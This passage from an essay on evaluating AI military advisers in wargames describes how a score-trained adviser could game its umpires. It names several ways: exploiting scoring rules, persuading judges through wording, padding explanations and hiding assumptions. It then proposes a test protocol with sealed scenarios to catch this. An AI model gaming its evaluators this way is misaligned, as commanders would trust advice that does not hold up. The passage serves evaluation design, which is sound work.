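Epstein measured consistency but not correctness, and a consistent umpire can still be wrong. Under the experiment's rulebook, a player who claims a 60 per cent chance must roll 9 or more, while one who claims 90 per cent needs 3 or more. Each listed advantage adds 1 to the roll and each drawback subtracts 1, up to a limit of 3. A player who claims 60 per cent, lists three advantages and admits no drawbacks therefore has a 75 per cent chance. Epstein's players followed a script, so none of them tried this, but an adviser trained on the results would soon learn to exaggerate. Designers can remove this exploit and keep the consistency by setting the starting chance independently of the player's claims.

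### Persuading the umpire instead

When umpires use judgment, an adviser can raise its score by improving its plan or its argument. If the argument is easier to improve, training will favour improving the argument. Human role players did something similar in the Army experiment. Once they had learned how the umpires made decisions, they skipped the first stages of the procedure and walked into the control room to argue their case. Yanoschik objected partly because they might see the enemy's positions there.

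An umpire who ignored all arguments would be no better, because a good new plan may need explaining. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe the same tension in court, where a judge must be open to persuasion without always siding with the more skilful advocate. They gave AI judges 15 appeal cases that had divided human judges, with arguments from stronger and weaker AI advocates on each side. They also cite earlier research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, though such research has mostly involved a single persuader with no opponent.

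Wargame designers can borrow this method by having a weak writer and a strong writer describe the same orders, then comparing the rulings. Suppose a judge changes 5 per cent of outcomes when it reads the same text twice, and 15 per cent when it reads the stronger writer's version instead of the weaker one. The wording then accounts for about 10 percentage points of the changes, and an adviser could learn to exploit this effect.

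The simplest defence is to give the umpire only the orders, in a fixed form that states units, routes, times and supplies. If a plan needs explaining, a technical expert can hear the explanation and pass the facts to the umpire, and Red can reply. This takes longer, and Red's adviser may be the better persuader.

### Scoring the reasons as well as the result

If visible points push players into what Frank called gamer mode, designers can remove the points. According to the foreword to Burns's handbook, the Naval War College still asks players to play to win but doesn't base its findings solely on a quantitative equation. Removing the points from an AI adviser's instructions changes little if its developers still use those points to train it.

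In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2011) argues that analysts should study why players made their decisions rather than which decisions they made. The argument draws on psychological research showing that people can't reliably predict what they would decide with different information, so a choice made in a game is a poor guide to what the same person would choose in a war. Beliefs are more stable, and often survive evidence against them. In a nuclear wargame in 2009, analysts therefore recorded the message each side meant to send by its actions and the message the other side received. Downes-Martin also wants analysts to study the umpires as players, because umpires decide how the world works in a game about an unfamiliar kind of conflict.

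Downes-Martin hypothesizes that people carry beliefs over from game to war. The case for grading an AI adviser's reasons is more practical, because the reasons can expose a plan's flaws. If the adviser recommends landing on the beach "because troops unload there as fast as at a pier," anyone who knows ports can see the mistake.

An adviser can game written explanations too. It can choose a landing beach by searching 10,000 plans, then write two pages justifying the choice by surprise. If graders give marks for mentioning supply, every plan will mention it. Downes-Martin warns that even people's statements about their own beliefs are too unreliable to use directly.

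Designers can require each adviser to name the assumptions its plan depends on and to predict, before a replay, its win rate if each one is false. Predictions made in advance are harder to fake. Suppose an adviser predicts that slower unloading would cut its wins from 70 per cent to 65, but it wins only 40 per cent of the replayed games. The adviser either misunderstood its own plan or hid the weakness, and a commander should distrust it in both cases.

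The adviser could respond by naming only harmless assumptions, so the designers should also change some rules it didn't name. It could also list a hundred assumptions, so they should limit how many it can name. If accurate predictions earned points, the adviser could choose a plan that always loses because its results are easy to predict, so it is safer to report prediction errors separately from the score.

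Epstein proposes dividing the score between software and a judge. The software checks everything it can check mechanically, the judge rules on the rest, and the organisers state the judge's share of the score. If that share is 15 per cent, persuading the judge can change an adviser's score by at most 15 points in 100, though that could still reverse the order of two advisers with similar scores.

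### A protocol for comparing three advisers

A defence ministry that wants to compare three AI advisers on the port exercise could combine these measures as follows.

1. Two hostile experts and a search program try to break the exercise. The program compares ten times as many plans as any adviser may. The designers repair what it and the experts find, and then freeze the rules.
2. Software draws 60 versions of the exercise, with different unloading rates, combat tables, turn lengths, final days and arrival times for Red's reserve. The advisers' developers get 40 for practice. An independent team keeps the other 20 sealed until the developers have handed over their finished advisers.
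3. For each sealed version, an adviser submits orders in the fixed form. In a separate document it names up to five assumptions and predicts its win rate if each is false.
4. Software plays every plan 50 times and keeps account of fuel, ammunition and surviving forces. Umpires who don't know which adviser wrote a plan review a random sample of games and each adviser's most one-sided wins. They log a reason for every result they cancel, and rule twice on a tenth of the sample.
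5. Red's players read each plan and choose a reply, and the software plays the plan again.
6. Analysts replay the plans with the named assumptions false, and with some unnamed rules changed. They publish the measures side by side and never use the sealed versions again.

Each adviser plays 1,000 games in step 4. If the true gap between two advisers has a standard deviation of 10 points across versions, the standard error of the average gap is about 3.2 points. Playing 4,000 games each on the same 20 versions would reduce it only to 2.5, while spreading those 4,000 games over 80 versions would reduce it to 1.6. Designers should therefore add new versions before adding more games per version.

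Suppose the results are these (again invented):

| Adviser | Wins, practice versions | Wins, sealed versions | Wins, sealed versions with Red informed | Largest prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 58% | 41% | 30 points |
| B | 66% | 63% | 57% | 6 points |
| C | 61% | 60% | 58% | 19 points |

A ministry that looked only at the practice versions would buy adviser A, whose score drops 20 points on rules it hasn't seen and another 17 when Red knows the plan. The 3-point gap between B and C on the sealed versions could be due to chance. But B predicted much better how its plans would fare if its assumptions were wrong, which is a good reason to choose it, because a commander would have a better idea of when not to follow those plans.

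The protocol would still miss any error common to all 60 versions. If Blue's ally stays in the war in all of them, a plan that would drive the ally away isn't penalized. Red's players are probably Blue's own officers, and the real enemy may respond in a way none of them thought of. The umpires may cancel a win that was a real discovery. A plan may use a loophole too rare for the search program to find, and an adviser may behave differently in a crisis it believes is real. The fixed form also accepts only orders to take the port, so an adviser can't recommend leaving it alone.
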